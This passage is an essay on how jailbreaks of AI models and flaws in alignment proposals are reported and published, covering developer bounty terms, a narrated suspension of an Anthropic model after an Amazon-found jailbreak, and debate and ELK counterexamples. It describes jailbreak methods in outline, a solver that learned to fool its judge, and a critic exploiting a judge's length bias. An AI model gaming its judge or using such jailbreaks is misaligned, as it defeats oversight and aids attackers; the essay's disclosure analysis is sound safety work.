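Many jailbreaks also work on several developers' models. FAR.AI, the safety research organisation that Gleave leads, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it tested by combining simple, published techniques. A jailbreak that works on several models is more like a flaw in a shared protocol than a bug in one library, and a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others' models vulnerable. Coordinators such as CERT/CC pass on such reports for software, but jailbreaks still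 have no established equivalent.

### What the developers' programmes cover

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the programmes of five developers in August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

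| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants only | NDA covers even repaired jailbreaks; publication needs Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | No NDA; finder may tell other affected developers and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants only | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages; publication needs OpenAI's consent |
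| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No process for agreeing a date |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address; its bounty excludes model issues | No process for agreeing a date |
| Meta | None; its disclosure terms exclude jailbreaks | No process for agreeing a date |

None of these programmes has a fixed deadline like Project Zero's 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers alone decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Anthropic comes closest to a deadline. It promises to start deploying a preliminary fix immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks.

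Legal protection is also uncertain. Many software companies promise a *safe harbour*, meaning that they won't sue or report a researcher who follows their rules. Trying to extract harmful answers normally breaks an AI developer's terms of use, and the safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the developer's security programme excludes them. Researchers accepted into a bounty programme have permission to try, but they have to keep what they find confidential.

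Developers also judge reports of flaws in their own models. Anthropic grades submissions to its bounty with an internal rubric and pays at its own discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a finding minor. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This is only one case, but it supports the complaint that reports lead to no action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help show negligence.

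Anthropic accepted open reporting and publication in its cyber jailbreak programme soon after the US government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5, but kept the stricter terms in its CBRN programme. Weapons information may justify more secrecy about the prompts and answers, but it is hard to see why a researcher should still need permission, a year after a jailbreak is fixed, to say that it existed.

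### A finder's steps

With the programmes as they are, a finder could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether the developer's programme covers this kind of jailbreak, and read the secrecy terms before applying. A signed NDA may prevent the finder from warning anybody else.
2. Report the method privately, with the affected model versions, the kinds of request it works on and how often it succeeds. Redact the dangerous parts of the answers, which the developer can reproduce, and propose a publication date.
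3. Tell the other developers whose models are probably affected, preferably on the same day.
4. Decide which details to withhold permanently.
5. Publish after the repair or on the agreed date.

The second step often fails because there is nowhere to send the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they knew inside the companies, which most researchers can't do. A finder without such contacts can send a short message to the general security address asking for a secure channel, and keep a dated copy. The message shouldn't contain the jailbreak, since the finder doesn't know who reads that inbox.

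Before the third step, a few attempts are usually enough to justify a warning, without testing the jailbreak thoroughly on every model on the market. Each attempt may break another company's terms. The warning can say that the method worked on one model and that other companies should check theirs.

### Publishing a finding without the prompt

One researcher followed roughly this course after accidentally discovering a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while building a research tool. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models without adjustment.

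The researcher began reporting it privately that month to the developers that had a way to receive reports, and later published the results without the prompt. The published account gives success rates for 23 models from seven providers on 179 forbidden requests. It outlines the prompt's ingredients, all of which others had already published, but leaves out how to combine them. Developers and government safety institutes can get a fuller private report on request.

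The published results are useful without the prompt. Several recent Anthropic models never complied with the jailbreak, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time and the DeepSeek models almost every time. A regulator can learn from this that much stronger safeguards are possible. The researcher also removed the ingredients one at a time and reported how much each mattered, but identified them only by number. Readers therefore know that a single ingredient accounted for most of the jailbreak's effect on several models, but not what that ingredient was.

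Outsiders can't check the figures, though. They come from one run on each model in each setting, and an AI model scored all the answers. The researcher also worried that naming the weakest models would show attackers which ones to target, and that even a general description might help somebody rebuild the prompt. Another jailbreaker published a prompt that used similar ideas soon afterwards, apparently without knowing of the first. So withholding the prompt probably added less safety than it seems to have, as with Google's quantum circuits, which other people matched in two months. It still kept a finished tool away from people who would never have built one, and readers lost little.

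### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 had classifiers that Anthropic had deliberately set to block many harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones.

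Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the findings, and then told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

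Accounts differ on how that conversation began. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who say Jassy raised the matter during a call already scheduled to discuss something else. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

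On Friday the government told Anthropic to take both models down. A source close to the company told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so that night it cut off access for everyone.

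The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Amazon probably notified Anthropic before Jassy's call, but the evidence is thin. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before the call, but they give no date and name no source. Anthropic evidently had the Amazon report by Friday evening, because in a statement that night it discussed what it believed to be the same document. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure whom Anthropic asked to review the report, implies that she received it before the order. None of this proves that Anthropic knew before Thursday.

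Amazon tested the model after its release on Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, so Anthropic can't have had more than about two days' notice before Jassy spoke to the government. That is less than even Project Zero's shortest deadline of seven days.

### Three views of the same jailbreak

The government said it had acted reluctantly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause or a speedy fix would have prevented the order.

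Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't already get. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence from the government. In later tests, it found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. It warned that no developer could release a model if governments recalled one over every narrow jailbreak. However, its first statement understated the finding by mentioning only the identification of known, minor flaws and omitting the demonstration code.

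Moussouris went further than Anthropic. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she runs, she argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and that Anthropic couldn't block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software. Her argument calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she also helped write the international standard on vulnerability disclosure. CyberScoop reports that dozens of other security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

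She was partly right about the repair. Anthropic did block the reported method, but the fix causes more false alarms. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that routine debugging tasks now go to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges the false alarms and says it will try to reduce them.

Officials and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what this jailbreak gave an attacker. An official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos, which suggests that the government was more worried about the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block. That worry has some basis in cryptography, where a weak attack often leads to a stronger one, as it did with the storage company MEGA. However, people had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards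 without finding a universal jailbreak, which made it less likely, though still possible, that a narrow one would quickly lead to access to the rest of those capabilities.

On the published evidence, Anthropic had the better case about this jailbreak. The government never released evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers an unusual ability. Nolan relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it. That would have justified much faster action, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion.

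### Reporting to a government before a repair

The government could pressure Anthropic or restrict access to the model, but it couldn't retrain the company's classifier. It chose a law so broad that restricting foreigners meant shutting out everyone, including security teams who were using the model to repair their own software.

The order produced a repair within 18 days, but it came before anyone had agreed on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic repaired something it considered harmless in order to get its model back. A researcher whose reports a developer had ignored for months might still conclude that calling the government works. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

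Other motives may have influenced the decision, so it is weak evidence of how a government would treat an ordinary report. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the decision. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

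The jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later were on their face more serious than Amazon's, but they didn't lead to a shutdown. AISI, a government body, found them by arrangement with OpenAI before the model's public release on 9 July. They were universal jailbreaks that let the model carry out long tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, and they often took only hours of work to find. OpenAI disclosed them in its own documentation. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security policy from the project disclose.io, the White House approved the wider release on 8 July. Because AISI found the jailbreaks before most people had access, nobody had to decide in an afternoon whether to recall a product. The two companies' relations with the White House also differed, and it is impossible to say how much that mattered.

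Government bodies can be good coordinators. The Dutch cyber security centre was one for the flaws in TETRA police radios, but its job was to pass on warnings and support repairs. Someone who finds a jailbreak should normally give the developer a written report and at least a few days before telling an official who can only restrict the model. If attackers are already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, it makes sense to send the same written report to the developer and the government at the same time.

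### Judging severity

In June, Anthropic and the government had no scale for rating jailbreaks. Cryptographers can state in bits how much computation an attack requires, even when they disagree about the attack, and software security has a common scoring system for vulnerabilities.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0, for a finding of no practical importance, to 4, for a critical one, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score depends on four things:

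- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the method

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the score is 0 and the other three questions don't matter. Otherwise the four scores together set a minimum, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the score of 0 with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score 0, because every scanner can now detect the flaw.

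Cryptographers measure a break against what the designers claimed, whereas Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic's approach is better for deciding how fast to act, but it can hide a failing safeguard. A classifier might miss many requests it was built to block, and every miss would score 0 as long as a rival's model gave the same answers. If all developers had weak safeguards, they could also make each other's jailbreaks look harmless.

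If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would presumably score 0 on this scale. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the scoring, but it doesn't mean there is anything wrong with the scale, which Amazon helped to write.

CNAS proposes four criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft. One is whether a jailbreak works only for a single question, for a conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this, though a model that completes a whole attack is far more dangerous than one that answers a question about it. CNAS has no separate measure of the skill needed to use the jailbreak.

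### Proposals for a shared system

The academic case for a common system came first. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that AI developers can't find all the flaws in their own systems, and that outsiders who find one have no dependable way to report it. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports with rules for the researchers who submit them, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it affects. Their proposals covered other flaws in general-purpose AI systems as well as jailbreaks, because the same problem arises with both.

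Barton-Cooper and Gleave adopt much of this for jailbreaks. They want developers to make four changes immediately. NDAs should cover prompts and harmful answers but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. Developers should publish their grading rubrics, preferably with a right of appeal to an independent expert. They should also accept reports all year round and regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and defences.

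In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. It would check who is submitting each report, grade the jailbreak with outside experts, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers provide, and report how long each developer took to fix the problem. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, which may be the start of a modest version. This open-source tool sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers don't have to take part.

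CNAS would give the central role to the US government. It wants the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates models, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, grade their severity and choose a proportionate response. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. A process like this would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic had to argue about severity by telephone.

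But the NSA is an awkward choice because it collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting government systems, and it might find a working jailbreak of a foreign competitor's model useful. CNAS would also let the process authorise public disclosure, taking that decision from researchers and giving it to an agency that may prefer to keep jailbreaks secret.

An independent clearing house would avoid part of that problem, but it would be an obvious target for spies and criminals because it would hold the most dangerous working jailbreaks for every major model. Critics had a similar fear about Europe's reporting rules for software flaws. The clearing house could reduce the risk by deleting prompts soon after developers fix their models, though developers would then have fewer old jailbreaks to test new models against.

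The events of June are also a reason not to tell governments at the same time as developers. An embargo can require officials to keep a secret, but it can't prevent them from using their legal powers before the fix is ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could answer that an independent grade would have calmed the argument, and it might have if officials had trusted the grader. It would be safer to give the developer a few days' head start, except for the most severe jailbreaks, and to send the government the grade together with the report.

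The best of these ideas, narrowing NDAs and opening a reporting channel, are also the easiest, because developers can do both without waiting for a new institution. Anthropic has already done so for cyber jailbreaks of one model.

### The case for publishing at once

Some people who find jailbreaks skip all this and post them on social media, partly because the alternatives are poor. There are better arguments for publishing. A developer can respond to a public jailbreak of a hosted model within days, so the dangerous period is short. Publication also warns every developer at once, including those with no reporting address, and lets outsiders check whether the fix works. Many jailbreaks combine familiar techniques, so other people may well know them already.

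These arguments are convincing when a jailbreak gives no more help than an ordinary search engine or a weaker model. A long embargo on such a finding protects little besides the developer's reputation.

They fail for a universal jailbreak that provides real help with weapons, because the harm doesn't build up gradually over the exposed period. Someone who extracts working instructions on the first day keeps them after the developer repairs the model, just as an eavesdropper keeps messages recorded before a cipher was replaced. The prompt may also keep working against open-weight models, which nobody can repair.

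About a month seems a reasonable deadline for a developer to act on a serious jailbreak of a hosted model. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build, test and agree on its new classifier in June, although it had unusually strong reasons to hurry. If the developer hasn't acted by the deadline, the finder can announce that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and when the developer heard about it. That puts nearly as much pressure on the company as publishing the prompt would. Publishing full details of an unrepaired flaw in a messaging app at least helps some users to leave, but the likely victims of a weapons jailbreak have no such choice, so the finder should keep withholding the prompt even after the deadline.

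## Criticising alignment proposals not yet in use

An *alignment proposal* is a suggested method for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Many exist only as papers or blog posts and are not used in any released model, so someone who finds a flaw in one has no vendor to warn or users to protect. The custom for candidate cryptographic schemes therefore seems to fit, which is to publish the flaw at once so that other researchers don't build on a bad idea.

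In a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared alignment to cryptography because designs in both fields have to withstand an intelligent search for their weak points. He advised researchers to make their ideas definite enough for others to criticise. Similarly, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's research method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. This report uses the comparison to argue for a general rule about when to publish a critique, which neither Yudkowsky nor ARC did.

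### ARC's contest on latent knowledge

In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the predictor's internal state may still reflect that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from that internal state.

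People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters do equally well on those. The *direct translator* gives the answer contained in the predictor's state, while the *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the owner needs the truth.

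ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that would avoid the human simulator. An entry qualified if it survived every counterexample already published. The top prize was for an approach ARC hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants submitted their proposals privately and agreed that ARC could post them with attribution. If several people sent the same idea, ARC might post it with a counterexample, which every later entry then had to survive.

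One group of entries tried to reward the reporter for being sensitive to what was really happening in the vault. A human simulator's answers depend only on the video, so a reporter whose answers also varied with the rest of the predictor's state looked more like a direct translator. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond was safe, the reporter could use irrelevant details of the state to answer "safe" nine times in ten and "stolen" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the state, as the strategy requires, but reveal nothing about the diamond.

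This counterexample is about as close as alignment research comes to a break. It takes a paragraph to state, anyone can check the reasoning, and it defeats a family of strategies. However, it shows only that those strategies fail in some world that ARC can describe. ARC said that such situations might or might not come up in practice, but it still counts them as failures, much as cryptographers count an attack as a break even if nobody could run it.

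There was little shame in being criticised in this game. Before the contest, ARC had published counterexamples to ideas from named researchers, and it then paid three of them retroactive prizes of $2,000 to $5,000. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, with no single prize above $20,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge.

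That convergence supports quick publication. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced eight awards from the first 30 proposals but put off publishing summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples until after the February deadline. Publishing them sooner might have spared later entrants some duplicate work. But ARC also wanted people to learn the problem by attempting it, and they would have learned less from reading the answers.

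### Debate and the obfuscated argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The person wouldn't need to understand the whole answer, because each debater could point out the weakest step in the other's argument. In an idealised version where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

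Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, later helped publish the most damaging critique of it, as one of HAWK's designers did for his own scheme. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Suppose, for example, that *x* is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that *x* isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. At most two of those assertions are false, but finding them would mean factoring *x*, which RSA encryption relies on being infeasible. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't identify a false assertion.

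Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might notice that factoring is the harder problem. They worried more about the general method, in which a dishonest debater repeatedly assumes a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After ten such steps, a wrong answer rests on about five false claims, and even the debater doesn't know which ones they are. An honest argument can look the same, because it may also be long and depend on every step. A judge who rejects all such arguments avoids being fooled by them but also rejects many true answers.

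They had no repair, and posted the problem publicly anyway. Other researchers spent the following years on it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power in the first major reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the opponent uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, which gives up much of the original shortcut.

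*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored the shortcut by changing the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one directly. If Alice has hidden one false claim among ten and doesn't know which it is, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice then can't expect to gain by challenging any of his estimates.

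Under the theorem, a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average if Bob has enough computing power. But the bound on Bob's work grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so "comparable effort" holds only if Alice makes few subclaims at a time.

An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10.

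The first version of this theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors. The theorem was stated precisely enough for other people to find the specific mistake, as they can with a candidate cryptographic scheme.

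The dispute about what the theorem means was harder to settle. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, that the theorem left open whether most questions have stable arguments. Beth Barnes commented that the paper's title was a bit misleading and that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Geoffrey Irving agreed. Barnes later added that the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. The paper's July 2026 revision kept the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

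*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds. If ρ is 4 and the argument is three levels deep, one debate has at least a 1 in 4^3 (1 in 64) chance of catching a false answer. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking everything would require judging 970,299 final claims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

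Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask people for judgements and can't inspect how they reach them. Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that debate could be trusted only for arguments small or robust enough that a random search would find a flaw, and within this mathematical model they were largely right.

A critic can also question the relevance of the theorems rather than their correctness. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that knowing which answers a judge could certify isn't enough, and that research on overseeing advanced AI should focus on what a model can learn.

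### Where the comparison fails

Debate is unusual among alignment proposals in having theorems. Most proposals make no claim as definite as "this scheme has 128 bits of security" for a critic to disprove. ARC admitted that the rules for its ELK prizes weren't "fully precise" and awarded the prizes at its discretion. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant posted two rough ideas and asked why they didn't qualify. ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered them. By contrast, anyone with the public key can check a forged HAWK signature by running the verification algorithm.

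Few critiques of alignment proposals can be run as code. Barnes and Christiano published diagrams of physics arguments, which a reader has to study to decide whether the flaw is really hard to find. Experiments help less than one might hope. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports different results for human and AI judges. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether debate works, because the proposal didn't include a required level of accuracy for judges.

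Alignment also has no body like NIST that can remove a proposal from consideration. HAWK's designers withdrew it within a day of the public announcement, but debate had no official status to lose, and an AI company can adopt it or ignore the critiques as it likes. One advantage is that researchers could spend five years repairing debate without a deadline. The disadvantage is that a proposal's reputation can keep it in consideration even if its supporters never answer a critique.

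Because of these differences, an alignment critique usually starts an argument, whereas a cryptographic break would settle one. That argument needs outside readers, so the differences are not a reason to keep the critique secret.

### What a proposal would have to state

For a critique to settle the matter, a proposal would have to specify:

- the kinds of model and task it covers
- what a dishonest model may know and how much computing power it may use
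- the highest acceptable error rate, and how many human judgements it takes to achieve it
- a small working version that other people can attack
- the result that would make its authors withdraw it

Suppose the supporters of debate claimed an error rate of at most 1% on a public set of medical questions, however hard the dishonest debater was trained to win. A critic could train a dishonest debater, run 300 debates and count the judge's mistakes. If the claim were true, only about one such test in a thousand would produce ten or more mistakes. Finding no mistakes would support the claim less strongly than finding ten would count against it, because a better-trained debater might still succeed.

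Barnes recommends a similar standard for experiments. She would rather test whether well-trained judges reach the correct answer very reliably than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. If so, their failure to find the problem is only weak evidence that it has gone away.

For prover-estimator debate, the most useful claim would be about stability, for example that 80% of the questions in some field have an honest argument with ρ no higher than 4. A critic could then sample questions and look for such arguments. If the critic found hardly any, the theorem would still be true, but there would be little reason to use the protocol in that field.

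### When a proposal reaches a product

A method can move from paper to product without an announcement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a form of debate. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Accuracy also held up better as training went on.

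That is still an experiment, but Li and colleagues note that large-scale training in mathematical reasoning has already used a debate-like method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The work they cite produced DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in November 2025. A critic therefore has to check whether a proposal is already in use, as with any candidate cryptographic scheme. Developers seldom publish their full training methods, so the critic may have to ask them.

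If a released model does depend on the method, researchers should next consider whether a stranger could use the critique to cause harm. A proof that debate fails on unstable arguments gives nobody a way to misuse a finished model. Researchers should publish such a proof promptly, because the model's customers have reason to know that its training provides less assurance than they thought. Giving the developer long notice would achieve little, since the developer can't patch a flaw in past training and might have to train the model again. A week to check the critique for errors would usually be enough.

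A critique is more dangerous if it includes inputs that exploit the weakness it describes. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. They had to limit its criticisms to 150 words. If a company used a judge with a similar but unknown weakness to decide which of a live coding agent's actions to block, anyone who read the critique could try to get a harmful action approved. The researcher should then report the inputs privately before publishing them, as with a jailbreak. If the weakness is already well known, as the preference for long answers is, delaying publication doesn't protect anyone.

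### Reasons to keep alignment research private

Some researchers have argued for withholding alignment work even when no product uses it. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that insights into alignment could also help people build powerful AI sooner. He thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to judge whether each idea was safe to share, and that explaining unfinished work to outsiders took too much time.

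The first of these reasons applies only weakly to critiques, since showing that a safety method fails rarely helps anyone build a more capable model. Secrecy also kept outsiders from pointing out mistakes early, a drawback cryptographers would recognise. In late 2020 Soares said that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed, and outsiders could learn little from the failure. This doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, since open programmes fail too.

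A newer worry is that AI models will learn from published critiques, because developers train them on text from the internet. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in the company's experiments on deceptive behaviour. Transcripts of those experiments had ended up in its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how models behave by training small models on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

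Those documents mostly portrayed how AI systems behave, so they are only indirect evidence about technical critiques. A critique might teach a model a specific trick, such as how to construct an obfuscated argument. But models can find tricks without reading about them. The critic in Google DeepMind's experiment learned to rely on long criticisms because they won, and the people in the 2020 debates discovered obfuscation by playing. Cryptographers have a rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An alignment method that works only while the model doesn't know the method's flaws would be a poor basis for trusting a very capable system.

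The case for withholding test questions is stronger. Irving hopes to build sets of problems that reveal whether debaters use obfuscated arguments, and a model that had seen the problems and answers in training could pass without being any more honest. Researchers can keep such tests off the public internet and share them with reviewers on request. They can also put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in sensitive documents so that developers can filter those documents out of training data. This works only if developers run the filter, so it is safer not to post the answers.
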